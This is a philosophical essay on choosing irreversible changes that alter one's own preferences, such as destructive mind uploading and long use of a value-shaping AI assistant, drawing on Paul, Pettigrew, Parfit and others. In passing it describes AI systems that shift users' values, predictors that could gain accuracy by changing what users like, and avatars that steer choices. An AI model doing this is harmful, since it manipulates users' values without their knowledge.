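# Deciding on irreversible changes that will alter your own preferences

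## The decision, and the terms needed to discuss it

People who have a child, emigrate, join an army or convert to a religion often end up with different priorities, and many of them can't go back. The standard theory of rational choice fits such decisions badly because it ranks options by what a person wants, and they can change what the person wants.

Suppose a company offers a woman of sixty a brain scan that would destroy her brain. Technicians would freeze the brain, analyse it layer by layer and map the connections between its neurons. They would then use the map to build and switch on a computer model that does what the brain did (an emulation). An essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) calls this procedure destructive uploading. It is one version of mind uploading, the proposed transfer or copying of a person's mind into a computer. David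 Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, also describes a slower version, in which artificial parts gradually replace the brain. Nobody can do either to a human yet. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives about 140,000 neurons for an adult fruit fly, 70 million for a mouse and 86 billion for a human, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

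Suppose a man of thirty is about to start using a personal AI assistant. He will use it every day for years, though he can cancel the subscription whenever he likes. It will draft his messages, suggest what he reads and talk through his plans with him. No single day with it will matter much, but after five years he will care more about getting things done and less about his old friends, and he will have stopped going to the choir he once arranged his week around. We assume for the example that the assistant has this effect; how far real assistants change their users' values has to be measured. A value-shaping assistant is one whose continued use changes its user's values, whether or not anyone intended it to.

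In both cases it helps to speak of an earlier self and a later self, meaning the same human being before and after the change, each with their own preferences. These terms leave open whether one person, strictly speaking, survives the change, which is much disputed in the case of the scan.

The woman knows she is facing a big decision, and the man probably doesn't. *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, names the two situations. A person who "opts" makes a decision knowing that it will transform their beliefs and values and that they can't take it back. Afterwards, they still think about the option they turned down and compare their life with it. A person who "drifts" also knowingly makes decisions, but never sees any of them as big. Only in retrospect is it clear that a series of small steps settled the shape of their life. Ullmann-Margalit's examples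 of drifting include marriages, careers and drug addiction, and daily use of an assistant would easily fit among them.

### An everyday calculation and what it assumes

The usual standard for rational choice under uncertainty is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. To find an option's expected utility, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

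The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The chance of rain is 0.6. The walker values staying dry with an umbrella at 5, getting wet at 0, and staying dry without an umbrella at 10. Taking the umbrella scores 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

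The calculation requires more than a ranking of the outcomes. Suppose the walker values the same three outcomes at 4, 2 and 8. Free and dry is still best and wet is still worst, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8, or 4.4, so leaving it is the better choice. The woman considering the scan may feel fairly sure that life as an emulation would be better than dying soon and worse than twenty more healthy years. She can't use this in a calculation until she can say roughly how much better and how much worse.

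However, people only need to follow the rule roughly. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), the philosopher L. A. Paul sets out a version for ordinary people, who can be rational even if they estimate values, overlook some outcomes and hold a few mistaken beliefs. Ordinary uncertainty is therefore not an objection to the rule.

Two other assumptions cause the trouble. The first is that the chooser can put some value on each outcome beforehand, as the walker can after being rained on before. The second is that the chooser's preferences stay fixed, so that the values the walker assigns at breakfast still apply at noon. The scan breaks both assumptions. Nobody has ever been an emulation, so the woman has no basis for valuing that outcome, and the emulation may not care about what she cares about. The assistant breaks mainly the second. The man can picture an ordinary day with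 it, but the preferences he would use to judge the next five years will change during that time.

Ullmann-Margalit compared decision theory with Newtonian physics, which holds for middle-sized objects but needs replacing for the very small and the very large. She thought decision theory worked for middle-sized decisions but that big ones might need separate treatment.

Some economists would deny that the second assumption ever fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing all fit a model in which tastes stay constant and only prices, incomes and information change. The entry's reply is that appetites shift with hormones, blood sugar and age, that most people remember having liked different things, and that self-restraint makes little sense if there are no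 future appetites to guard against. The reply is persuasive, but the dispute matters less to a chooser than it may seem. If the man's new indifference to the choir is really an old taste responding to new information, his earlier self still lacks that information, so the first assumption fails instead of the second.

### What a transformation changes

Paul's terms distinguish these two failures. In an epistemic transformation, a person learns something from an experience that they could not have learned without having it. Her example is Mary, a character invented by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she walks out and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. A personal transformation changes a person's core preferences, or what it is like to be that person.

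Each can happen alone. Someone who grew up in the United States and tries Vegemite for the first time learns a taste that no description would have taught them, but is otherwise unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives this as an example of a change that is probably only epistemic. Paul (2019) remarks in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* that people rarely agonise over experiences like this, since they can skip them or try them and move on.

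A slow change of politics, by contrast, can alter a person's deepest preferences without giving her any experience she couldn't have imagined. Suppose a woman wants high taxes and open borders at twenty-five but neither at fifty, after taking on a mortgage, working with different colleagues and reading many newspapers. Her younger self could have imagined these experiences, whereas someone who has never seen color can't imagine seeing red. Some political and religious changes are more dramatic. The encyclopedia gives the example of Saul on the road to Damascus, whose whole way of living changed along with his beliefs.

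Becoming a parent is Paul's main example of both at once. She argues that before having a first child, nobody can know what it is like to see and touch their own newborn, or to live through the exhaustion and intense emotion that follow. The experience also often replaces a person's central preferences with new ones. Paul reserves the phrase "transformative experience" for experiences that do both. She concludes that nobody can rationally choose parenthood by imagining what it would be like, though many philosophers reject this conclusion. The philosopher Felipe Pereira points out in *Transformative Experiences* that no experience is guaranteed to transform everyone who has it, and some people may not be transformed by having a first child.

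The scan would count as both kinds if anything does. The assistant seems more like the politics example, which involves personal change but little new experience. But a long habit of confiding in a machine might gradually become transformative in both ways, as love can. The Stanford entry follows one relationship from a smile through coffee to dinner, and none of these steps is transformative. Decades later, the couple can see that they could never have imagined such a bond and that it has reshaped what they want.

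### Why a change may be permanent

People call a change "irreversible" when nobody can undo it, but also when the person it has changed doesn't want to undo it. Using one word for both causes a good deal of confusion.

An irreversible change is one that is impossible or very difficult to undo, and irreversibility comes in degrees. Ullmann-Margalit observes that people reverse much of what they do by apologising, compensating or retreating, which takes some time or money. Her big decisions can't be reversed without ruinous losses, if at all. The scan is completely irreversible because the brain no longer exists afterwards. Parenthood is nearly as irreversible. Paul notes that some parents find that the life doesn't suit them, but they remain parents.

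Unwillingness to return is the state of a changed person who could go back but no longer wants to, because of the change itself. In Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew cites research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift towards those of the society they join. For example, a woman might move from Lisbon to Oslo at twenty-eight. Ten years later, she still has her Portuguese passport and a room at her parents' home, and she can easily afford the flight. She stays only because her values have changed, and the life she left now seems cramped to her, though it didn't when she lived it.

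Her neighbour, also from Lisbon, longs to go home but would lose his pension and have to pull his children out of school. His move has become irreversible to a degree, though he is willing to reverse it. One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether each person would go back if the return were free and painless. Even that test misses people who moved for higher wages and stay for the same reason, since they are acting on a preference they had before they moved.

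Paul points out that an experience can have an effect nobody can undo even when the act itself is easy to reverse. The woman in Oslo could move back tomorrow, but she would still be someone who had spent ten years in Norway. Ullmann-Margalit suggests that for a person whose core has changed, going back on the decision may not even be a meaningful idea, though they can wish to be who they were in roughly the way one might wish to be a Rothschild.

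The assistant can use this distinction to decide which safeguards are worth having. The man can cancel in a minute, so he doesn't need a right to cancel or a refund. If something keeps him there, it will be that he no longer misses the choir, and neither safeguard prevents that.

### Wanting to want something

People also have preferences about what their preferences should be, which philosophers call second-order or higher-order preferences. The Stanford entry on preferences gives the standard example of an addict who prefers smoking but would prefer not to have that preference. Some philosophers use this idea to explain how a desire can be criticized by the person's own standards, without appeal to outside ones.

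Higher-order preferences can help the man with the assistant notice that his tastes are changing. He might want to remain someone who turns to friends for advice. If his taste for their advice fades while that wish survives, he will feel the conflict, as the smoker does. But if the wish fades too, he will feel no conflict, and after five years he will describe his satisfaction just as a man who had simply matured would.

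People may care where their desires come from. The entry on preferences illustrates this with Elijah Millgram's example of a car salesman who makes himself like the useless accessories his brand sells so that he will be better at his job. Then the dealer lays him off and offers him a car with all of them fitted. He remembers how he came to like them, and he doesn't act on the liking. Millgram concludes that it was never a genuine desire. That seems too strong, since many genuine tastes began with marketing. The example does suggest that a preference may weaken when its owner knows how it came about, which someone who drifts into a preference never learns.

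### Refusing, deferring, trying, committing

A person facing a big decision usually has four options, though discussions often treat it as a yes or a no. Refusing means turning the change down. Deferring means leaving the decision for later. Trying means accepting limited exposure to the change with a planned chance to stop, as in a trial period. Committing means going ahead without a planned chance to stop.

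The reasons for deferring differ from the reasons for refusing. Someone who defers may learn something in the meantime, and economists call the gain from being able to decide later with better information "option value". But waiting also means forgoing the benefits of the change for a time, and the offer, or the person, may no longer be there later. The woman of sixty may fall ill. Sometimes deferring is impossible. In the thought experiment that opens Paul's précis, Dracula appears at midnight and offers to make someone a vampire, now or never, so asking for another week amounts to refusing.

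Ullmann-Margalit thought people naturally and reasonably turn to trying, which means breaking a leap into steps they can take back. A couple lives together before marrying. An academic with an offer from a country she has never seen teaches there for a term, then brings her family for a year, then decides. Trying is different from having a cushion against failure. The Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions* gives the example of securing housing before emigrating, which makes the move less precarious but no less of a commitment.

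Of the four options, the woman can refuse, defer or commit, but she cannot run a trial because the scan destroys the brain. The man can do all four, and he would lose almost nothing by running a trial. The danger is that he will start what feels like a trial, never set a date to review it, and so commit without having chosen to. Ullmann-Margalit offers small steps as a remedy for a frightening decision, but people also drift into commitments that way.

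### Where evidence can come from

Philosophical argument can show that a rule doesn't fit a type of choice, or that people are treating two things as one. We can see without interviewing emigrants that having a cheap ticket home differs from wanting to use it, but we can't learn from argument how many emigrants stop wanting to use it. Economic models have a similar strength and limit. An economist specifies what a chooser knows and when, then derives the value of waiting. The answer is precise but only as good as the assumptions, which commonly include fixed preferences.

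Medicine provides evidence from people who have actually gone through such changes. Patients consent to irreversible treatments, including some that alter what they want, and doctors may follow them for years. Researchers can learn what is possible from a single case, and how often it happens from a cohort, a group of patients followed over time. But the follow-up answers always come from the later self, whose preferences may have changed. Experiments are better at separating cause from coincidence because researchers assign people to conditions at random. No ethics committee would let them assign parenthood this way, so they mostly study smaller choices.

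There are no patients or experiments to study for the scan, so surveys have to be used instead. They record what people now think they would want, a judgement that Paul's argument puts in doubt. For the assistant, usage records can show what people asked for and accepted month after month, without relying on memory. Finding out what the same people would have come to value without the assistant also requires a comparison group.

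## Philosophical arguments: can a changed life be valued in advance?

Paul thinks nobody can value a transformed life in advance by imagining what it would be like to live it. Philosophers have been arguing with her for more than a decade, mostly about how much a person can learn instead from friends who have been through the change, from similar experiences, from statistics and, more recently, from AI.

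### No number to work with

Her 2014 book, *Transformative Experience*, opens with a chapter called *Becoming a Vampire*. It presents the same now-or-never offer as her Dracula story, and all the reader's friends have already accepted. They used to share most of the reader's interests and views. Now they love their new lives, drink the blood of cows and chickens, and wouldn't go back even if they could. When the reader asks for details, they say a human can't understand. So the reader can't compare the two lives by what each is like. Taking the friends' word for it seems suspect too, because their preferences are now vampires' preferences.

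Nobody will ever face this choice, but Paul thinks would-be parents are in much the same position. She compares them to Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room. Before Mary leaves, she doesn't know whether seeing red will delight or frighten her. Even if she knew she would be frightened, she wouldn't know how intense the fear would be. In the same way, a first child might bring joy, or it might bring anger and despair, as it does for many parents with postnatal depression.

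The philosophers Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, set the argument out in steps, with Paul's advice on the wording of the third:

1. Some life decisions, including whether to have a child, may lead to an experience that is epistemically transformative for the chooser.
2. If an experience is epistemically transformative for someone, they don't know beforehand what it would be like.
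3. If they don't know what it would be like, they can't rationally judge how valuable it would be for them.
4. If they can't judge that, they can't rationally choose between options when one of them would lead to the experience.
5. So there are life decisions that people can't make rationally.

Step 2 is true by definition, and most of the replies attack step 1 or step 3.

The expected-utility rule needs only a rough value for each outcome, but Paul thinks the chooser doesn't have even that, like someone buying a lottery ticket with no idea what the prize is. Other rules have the same problem. A cautious chooser can pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and a bold one can pick the option whose best outcome is best, but although they don't need probabilities, they still need to know how good or bad the outcomes would be. A diner at an unfamiliar restaurant in the Midwest can play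 safe with the steak because she has eaten good and bad seafood before. When she chooses between marmalade and Vegemite on her first visit to Australia, she can't rank the outcomes because she doesn't know what Vegemite tastes like. She might guess right, just as some people expect to love parenthood and then do, but Paul would attribute that to luck.

Paul's conclusion applies only to people who choose by what the new life would be like for them, which she takes to be the normal modern way of deciding. Earlier generations often had children because they needed an heir or more workers on the farm, and her argument doesn't apply to them. Bykvist and Stefánsson, in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017), likewise point out that her conclusion assumes this "cultural paradigm" of rational choice.

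Other considerations can sometimes settle the choice on their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Rachel McKinnon's argument that for someone with severe depression and a risk of suicide, the alternative to gender transition may be bad enough to make transition rational, even if they can't know exactly what it will be like. Paul accepts that this can happen, and gives the example of foreigners who are offered a lot of money to try Vegemite. But she thinks the experience of having a child might be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else. *Rational transformative decision-making* (Villiger 2023) reports that several philosophers disagree and think the values people already know are often enough to rank the options. Paul's worry is hardest to dismiss when the change is permanent. A woman with a month to live gives up little by having the brain scan, but her life as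 an emulation could be long and awful.

### Choosing in order to find out

In a talk for the website Edge, Paul imagines a breakfast menu in Thailand that offers pineapple, which the diner likes, and durian, which she has never tasted. One chef calls durian's taste indescribable, and others compare it to eating vanilla ice cream by a sewer. The diner can't choose by comparing their tastes, but she can order the durian because she enjoys discovering things, or flip a coin, since it's only breakfast.

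For big decisions, Paul proposes that people choose according to whether they want to discover who they will become. Her *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019) applies this to parenthood. A woman who chooses to have a child on this basis wants to find out what it is like to be the person she would become, and she accepts that suffering may be part of it. She isn't predicting that she will be happy. A man who refuses on this basis prefers to stay who he is, at least for now. He doesn't have to claim that fatherhood would make him miserable, and he can state his preference even if every expert tells him he would be happier as a father.

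This solves part of the problem, because the chooser only has to value finding out about the unknown life rather than the life itself, and people can do that beforehand. It also gives childless people a decent answer to relatives who insist they would change their minds. The choice still has a point if the outcome is bad because, as Rushton presents the idea in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, living through hardship and managing it is also revealing.

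Curiosity settles much less when the change is permanent, because the consequences last long after the chooser has found out what the change is like. A diner knows what durian tastes like after one mouthful and can have pineapple the next day, whereas a new mother may learn a great deal within weeks about what it is like to have a child, and then has a child for life. Curiosity is a good reason to risk one breakfast, but Paul gives no way of working out how far it can justify the next twenty years. It also gives no reason to choose parenthood over heroin addiction, since either would reveal a new self. Paul can answer that other things count too, and she does say that objective moral values should play a role in who people make themselves into. But then the choice rests largely on those values and on whatever the chooser knows about heroin.

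The scan adds another difficulty, because even if the woman chooses it to discover who she will become, she will discover nothing if the emulation is somebody else. The man with the AI assistant has almost the opposite problem. He could sensibly ask whether he wants to find out what he would be like after five years of using it, but nothing about signing up prompts him to ask.

### Babysitting, cats and a good imagination

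Perhaps people know more beforehand than Paul allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several versions of this reply. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who helped raise a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, has at least some evidence of what parenthood is like. Meena Krishnamurthy argues that people can know what it is like to have a child from similar experiences, and babysitting or raising a cat does have some things in common with parenting. Nathaniel Sharadin points to the parts of parenthood that aren't mysterious. Parents lose money and sleep, for example, and many philosophy graduate students already know what that is like.

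Paul had already said that looking after other people's children can teach someone to hold a baby or change a nappy, but doesn't bring the hormonal and emotional changes that come with having one's own. She answered Harman in *Transformative choice*, her 2015 replies to a journal issue on her work. According to the Stanford entry, she suggested that Harman might really have known what becoming a parent is like, in which case the transformation had happened earlier.

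That reply is consistent, but it concedes a lot. If having a little brother or working as a nanny for a few years can provide the relevant experience, some childless people aren't in Mary's position, and childlessness alone doesn't show which ones. Dougherty and colleagues go further, arguing that partial knowledge is often enough. Someone who has always hated soy sauce, parmesan and anchovies has good reason to turn down Vegemite after reading that it tastes intensely salty and savoury. A kindergarten teacher who loves being around children and doesn't much mind the mess has some idea of how much he would value being a father.

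This works only if the person has experienced something similar. Paul borrows the philosopher David Lewis's remark that hearing Vegemite is like Marmite doesn't help someone who has never had Marmite. A person deaf from birth who is considering a cochlear implant may have experienced nothing that resembles hearing. The woman considering the scan is in a slightly better position, since an emulation might still have familiar thoughts and memories, but she can't tell how much of her present life would carry over.

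Amy Kind's reply, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that imagination comes in degrees. Most people can imagine babysitting for the first time, and someone with a good enough imagination could build up from there to imagining parenthood. Ordinary and transformative experiences would then differ only in how hard they are to imagine. Nomy Arpaly has less confidence in people's imaginations. She thinks they often fail because the details don't occur to people. For example, few people have considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the giraffe's stomach.

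Paul rejected a similar view in her reply to the philosopher Jenann Ismael. Paul agrees that people can and should train their imaginations, but thinks there is still a limit to what imagination can teach them. Her example is someone who tells a Vietnam veteran that he knows what the war was like because he has seen a graphic film about it. The veteran would be right to object. But people can lack the knowledge Paul has in mind and still know roughly how good or bad something would be. The filmgoer can reasonably judge that combat would be terrible for him, and that is enough for him to decide to stay away.

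### The closet everyone is glad to have entered

Dougherty and colleagues' best-known example separates knowing what an experience is like from knowing its value. Mary reads a flyer for a funfair with a "Mystery Closet", where customers have an experience that almost nobody has had before. Thousands have gone in, all of them say they greatly valued it, and entry is free. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but it would obviously be rational for her to go. The same reasoning works for bad experiences. Most people have never suffered extreme torture, but they can still be sure they wouldn't accept it for a couple of dollars.

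So step 3 of the argument is false as it stands. Paul has agreed, in correspondence with the three philosophers, that Mary can rationally trust the testimony here. But Paul worries that people's reports vary widely in real-life decisions, such as whether to have a child. Her 2015 article notes that many surveys found lower average life satisfaction among parents with children at home than among people without, while other studies gave mixed results. She also imagines two women who follow such averages. Sally has always thought a child would make her happy but decides against having one because of the averages. Anne has always expected motherhood to make her miserable but, in a world where the averages favour parents, has a child because of them. Paul finds both choices bizarre, since the women ignore their own feelings about one of the most personal decisions there is.

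Dougherty and colleagues don't find Anne bizarre, because she changed her mind about how parenthood would suit her after getting new evidence. They suspect that Paul confuses two ways a decision can be personal. It can aim at satisfying the chooser's own desires, or it can rely on the chooser's own imagination. Authenticity plausibly requires the first, and Anne's decision meets that requirement even though her evidence came from strangers. They are right as far as evidence goes, and I think most readers would agree.

 

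Paul also raises a better objection to Anne's reasoning. Suppose everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy seems content, and experts predict that you would be too. (Real lobotomies often went much worse.) That would not be a good reason to have one. If the operation itself makes people glad they had it, their gladness isn't independent evidence that it was good for them. This problem doesn't arise with the Mystery Closet, because its customers presumably come out with the same tastes they went in with. Testimony can therefore make up for an epistemic transformation much more easily than for a personal one.

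### Probabilities over possible values

Richard Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, tries to repair the expected-utility rule. A person who doesn't know how much they would value an outcome can assign probabilities to the values it might have for them. Suppose a diner values marmalade at 4. She thinks there is a 0.4 chance that she would value Vegemite at 10 and a 0.6 chance that she would value it at 1. The expected value of Vegemite is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6, which is more than 4, so she should try it.

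Paul objects to calculations like this because labelling an outcome "Vegemite tastes delicious" doesn't give it a value. The diner would have to know how intense the deliciousness is, and only tasting can teach her that. She could reply that she is uncertain about the intensity too, and assign probabilities to its different levels. This is legitimate, but a small change in her estimates may then change the answer. If delicious Vegemite is worth 8 to her instead of 10, the score drops to 3.8 and she should stick with marmalade. Pettigrew shows that ignorance of a value needn't stop the calculation, but whether the result deserves any trust depends on where the numbers came from.

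Dougherty and colleagues regard this as an ordinary problem of thin evidence, and illustrate it with a case from Adam Elga. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. This is some evidence about whether the next object will be toothpaste, but it's hard to say how likely that is. Some philosophers think a reasonable person would hold a range of probabilities here instead of a single one. Someone deciding whether to have a child is in a similar position after reading parenting blogs and surveys and watching two friends fall apart and a third thrive. On this view, the difficulty isn't peculiar to transformative experience.

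Sarah Moss defends Paul's conclusion without assuming there is anything special about knowing what an experience is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her argument with invented figures. Suppose half the people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10 percent of those who decline an epidural do. A pregnant woman might conclude from the first figure that her own chance is 50 percent. But if she is going to decline an epidural, or can't rule it out, she doesn't know that her chance is 50 percent. She may belong to what Moss calls an alternative reference class, a group for which the general figure is wrong.

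Knowing about the epidural makes this manageable. If a third of the women decline one, the figure for the rest must be 70 percent, and a woman who thinks she is equally likely to go either way can put her chance at 40 percent. The problem is more serious when nobody has identified the trait that matters. A would-be father may have a quirk of temperament, which no survey has measured, that would lead him to regret having children. Moss's argument also depends on a demanding principle, that people should act only on probabilities they know. *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action* (Pettigrew, 2017) discusses this principle. People buy insurance and change jobs without knowing that no hidden trait makes them an exception, and it seems harsh to call them all irrational. Moss does give them a reason to be less confident in a figure drawn from people who differ a lot from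 one another.

The woman with the epidural knows what the possibilities are. A childless man can list sleepless nights, pride and expense, and still leave out the thing that will matter most to him. Decision theorists call this unawareness, and Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have written about how to reason under it. He can't give a probability to something he hasn't thought of, but people learn which kinds of situation tend to surprise them, and he may notice that every parent he knows was surprised by something. So he can keep some savings and some free time in his working week without knowing what they're for. For someone considering the brain scan, the possibility of surprise is a reason against it, since nothing held in reserve would let her undo it.

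Ruth Chang (2015) separates choices in which a later event, such as an experience, transforms the person from choices in which the act of choosing does so. She thinks the standard theory can handle the first kind, which includes Paul's examples, and she is more interested in the second. She argues that in some hard choices, as when someone is torn between becoming a doctor and becoming a philosopher, neither option is better and they aren't equal either. By committing to one, the person gives themselves a new reason for it, and so partly makes themselves who they are.

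Paul's reply to Krister Bykvist, who wanted to treat the unknown and the change of self separately, also applies here. She says the two come together in life-defining cases, where the choice stands on "shifting sands" because making it changes what the chooser cares about. Chang is right that uncertain events are nothing new for decision theory. An event that changes the values people use to judge it is harder to handle, though Dougherty and colleagues point out that philosophers worried about this long before Paul's vampire example.

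### Whether AI can make the prediction

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that AI couldn't supply a number for the value of a changed life in advance. He assumes that the AI works under ideal conditions and draws correct conclusions from whatever data exist, so a better model wouldn't by itself refute his argument.

He starts by contrasting values with probabilities. A system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend is trained on records of who did and who didn't, and its output is a number between 0 and 1 that means the same thing to everyone. Values have no such common scale. The walker in the umbrella example valued the three outcomes at 5, 0 and 10. Doubling those numbers and adding 5 gives 15, 5 and 25, which work just as well. Taking the umbrella now scores 15 and leaving it scores 13, so the advice is the same. If another walker reports that a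 dry walk without an umbrella was worth 25, the first walker learns nothing, because she doesn't know what scale he is using.

People can convert Celsius into Fahrenheit because they know where water freezes and boils on both scales. Villiger, following Yoaav Isaacs, says that a chooser would likewise need two points where her values and other people's match in order to convert their values to her own scale. He doesn't think there are any such points. Pettigrew has proposed a way of matching people's scales, and the Stanford entry leaves open whether it succeeds.

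Researchers could ask parents to rate parenthood from 1 to 7. That gives a system something to predict, but the step from 3 to 4 may not equal the step from 6 to 7, people may mean different things by "liked", and how much people like a life is only part of what makes it valuable. A system could also predict choices rather than values, as Netflix does. Villiger thinks this is pointless for transformative choices, since the people whose behaviour the system would learn from didn't know which option was best either. That goes a little too far, because parents who choose to have a second child know what having a first was like, and their choice is some evidence of how they now value parenthood.

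Bioethicists have suggested a tool that might do better, a patient preference predictor, which would use the choices of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would want. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version that would also use the patient's own emails, blog posts and social media. Others have since suggested that conscious patients who can't decide might consult it. Major medical decisions are often transformative, so if the tool worked for them, it ought to work for parenthood.

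Villiger answers with a dilemma. Suppose the system finds that a woman watches a lot of baby videos and writes fondly about children in her diary. This predicts nothing without a rule, such as that people who watch more baby videos value parenthood more. That rule comes from other people's values, and her data only place her in a narrower group. The system could instead use a rule drawn from her own life, perhaps that the options she wrote about most warmly have always turned out best for her. But that rule is based on how she valued jobs and holidays, and there is no obvious reason why warm writing should predict the value of something she has never experienced. Villiger asks what she should do if the two predictions disagree.

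A strong reply is that she shouldn't care where a prediction comes from as long as it's accurate. A doctor who says that eight in ten patients like you recover is generalising from a group, and few people would call it irrational to act on that. Villiger also accepts that someone who has liked all of a director's films will probably like the next one. If we had to reject every prediction based on other people or other experiences, we would have very few left.

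Villiger grants accuracy for the sake of argument. He says that the woman would still be a stranger to the person she would become, and that she could not learn from any prediction how much weight she ought to give that person's preferences. His point about scales also offers a more direct answer. Calling a prediction accurate requires something to check it against. People can check a forecast of rain by looking outside, but to check a prediction about parenthood they would have to ask the mother five years later, and the child would have helped to form the preferences behind her answer. A system could always be right about what mothers will say, but it could also always be right about what lobotomy patients will say, and that would not show that a lobotomy was good for them. Accuracy is enough for the Mystery Closet, and for any life change that leaves people's basic values alone. When a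 change alters those values, people have to decide whose standards to use before they can say what an accurate prediction would be.

AI might still help people get to know their later selves in advance. In theory, developers could train a language model on a woman's personal data, have it simulate becoming a parent, and let her chat with it. Villiger objects that she would be talking to an imitation of her later self and of a parent, not to either one. He sees no reason why this should work better than talking to a real mother who was much like her before giving birth. How parenthood changes people also depends on the child they have. In *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) object to calling these systems "digital twins". Companies market them as faithful copies of a person's identity and values.

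Simplified simulations of a future self already exist, and they influence people. Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?* describes an experiment with almost 200 people facing a tough decision. Some talked to one avatar of their future self, some to two, and some to three, with the third avatar representing a path the AI had suggested. A control group simply imagined their futures. Of those who met all three avatars, 20 percent said they would choose the AI's suggestion. According to UCLA Anderson Review, participants gave the avatars an average of 5.58 out of 7 for helping them see whether a path was meaningful and true to their values. The review also warns that showing people a single future self can subtly steer them. Finding an option they hadn't thought of helps people in this situation. But the avatars showed only positive futures, and the ratings were collected right after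 the conversations, too early to show whether any avatar resembled the person the participant later became.

A predictor would have even less evidence for the brain scan, because nobody has lived as an emulation and so there is no group whose values it could borrow. A chatbot trained on the woman's emails could describe life as an emulation fluently, but it would be drawing on other people's guesses. There is more evidence for the man with the assistant, since many people have used one long enough to report on it. But he should be careful about asking the assistant itself, because, as Villiger notes, a system that predicts preferences can become more accurate either by learning what its users like or by changing what they like to match its predictions.

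## Philosophical arguments: should present or future preferences decide?

Suppose a perfect forecaster visits the man who is about to start using the AI assistant and describes his next five years in detail. In the third year he'll leave the choir, and he won't miss it. He'll say he can't think why he used to give up his Thursdays for it. He believes her and is horrified. Paul's worry that nobody can value a transformed life in advance no longer applies, because the man knows exactly how he'll value it. But he still has to choose whether to use the assistant, knowing that what he now considers a great loss won't seem like a loss to him later.

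The usual advice is to act on what you believe and value, which assumes that you have one set of values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) suggests that the man could use the values he has now, the ones he'll have when he is living with the result, the ones he'll hold for longest, or a mixture. Pettigrew himself struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, partly because he had watched friends become parents and start to value time with their children above time with their friends.

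### The Russian who didn't trust his older self

The best-known case comes from Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. A young Russian socialist stands to inherit large estates. He wants the peasants to have the land, but he expects to lose his ideals as he gets older. So he signs a document that will give the land away when he inherits it. Only his wife can revoke the document, and he makes her promise not to, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Years later he is comfortable and conservative, and he asks her to revoke the document.

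Parfit thinks she should refuse. This is puzzling because people can normally release others from promises made to them. Parfit argues that the older man is, in an ethically important sense, not the person to whom she made the promise. He therefore can't release her from it, just as a son can't release his father from a promise to the son's mother. Parfit thinks that what matters in ethics is often how strongly two selves are connected through memories, beliefs and values, and that this connection can fade while the same human being lives on.

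But we can explain the wife's refusal without supposing that her husband has become a different person. As a young man, he asked for a promise he couldn't later cancel, and people can give up that kind of power if they want to. Someone who hands over his car keys at the start of a party may ask his friend not to return them, whatever he says later. The friend should keep the keys, though nobody thinks the drunk man is a different person. Some psychiatric patients make a similar arrangement with their doctors, known as a Ulysses contract. The Russian's case is harder because he will never be grateful, whereas the drunk man probably will be in the morning.

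The generosity of the young Russian's plan also matters. If a young aristocrat instead made his wife promise never to let him give his land away, and at fifty he had come to care about the peasants and begged her to let him, few people would want her to refuse. So the original case may show only that many readers prefer the young man's values, and it is weaker support than it seems for a general rule that earlier preferences should decide.

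Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) is closer to Parfit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thought that people's beliefs and desires form the core of who they are, so a decision that changes them produces a "different person". People can't use their values to justify such a decision, because it is a choice between sets of values. She concluded that people make their most fundamental choices freely and without reasons. She also suggested asking which preferences the chooser would prefer to have. For example, Pettigrew's character Giang values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued frivolity a little more, so he has a reason to spend more time with his friend Gail, who gets the balance right. But wishes about preferences can change too. After a year with Gail, Giang may want to be sillier still, and then he has to decide which wish counts.

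If a big enough change makes someone a different person, the woman considering the brain scan has a strong reason to refuse, because any bliss the emulation felt would not benefit her. The encyclopedia describes Rebecca Chan's similar reply to Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should try to believe in God because the reward might be infinite. Chan says that if faith would turn an unbeliever into someone else, the believer's happiness does the unbeliever no good. This argument is harder for the man with the assistant to make, because his values will change a little at a time and he'll remember everything.

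Yoaav Isaacs thinks there isn't much of a problem here. He says people should do whatever best serves their current preferences, given their current beliefs, even if this frustrates the preferences they will have later. On this view, the man should refuse the assistant, or use it only in ways that keep him singing. The woman should have the scan only if she now wants there to be an emulation of her who lives that life.

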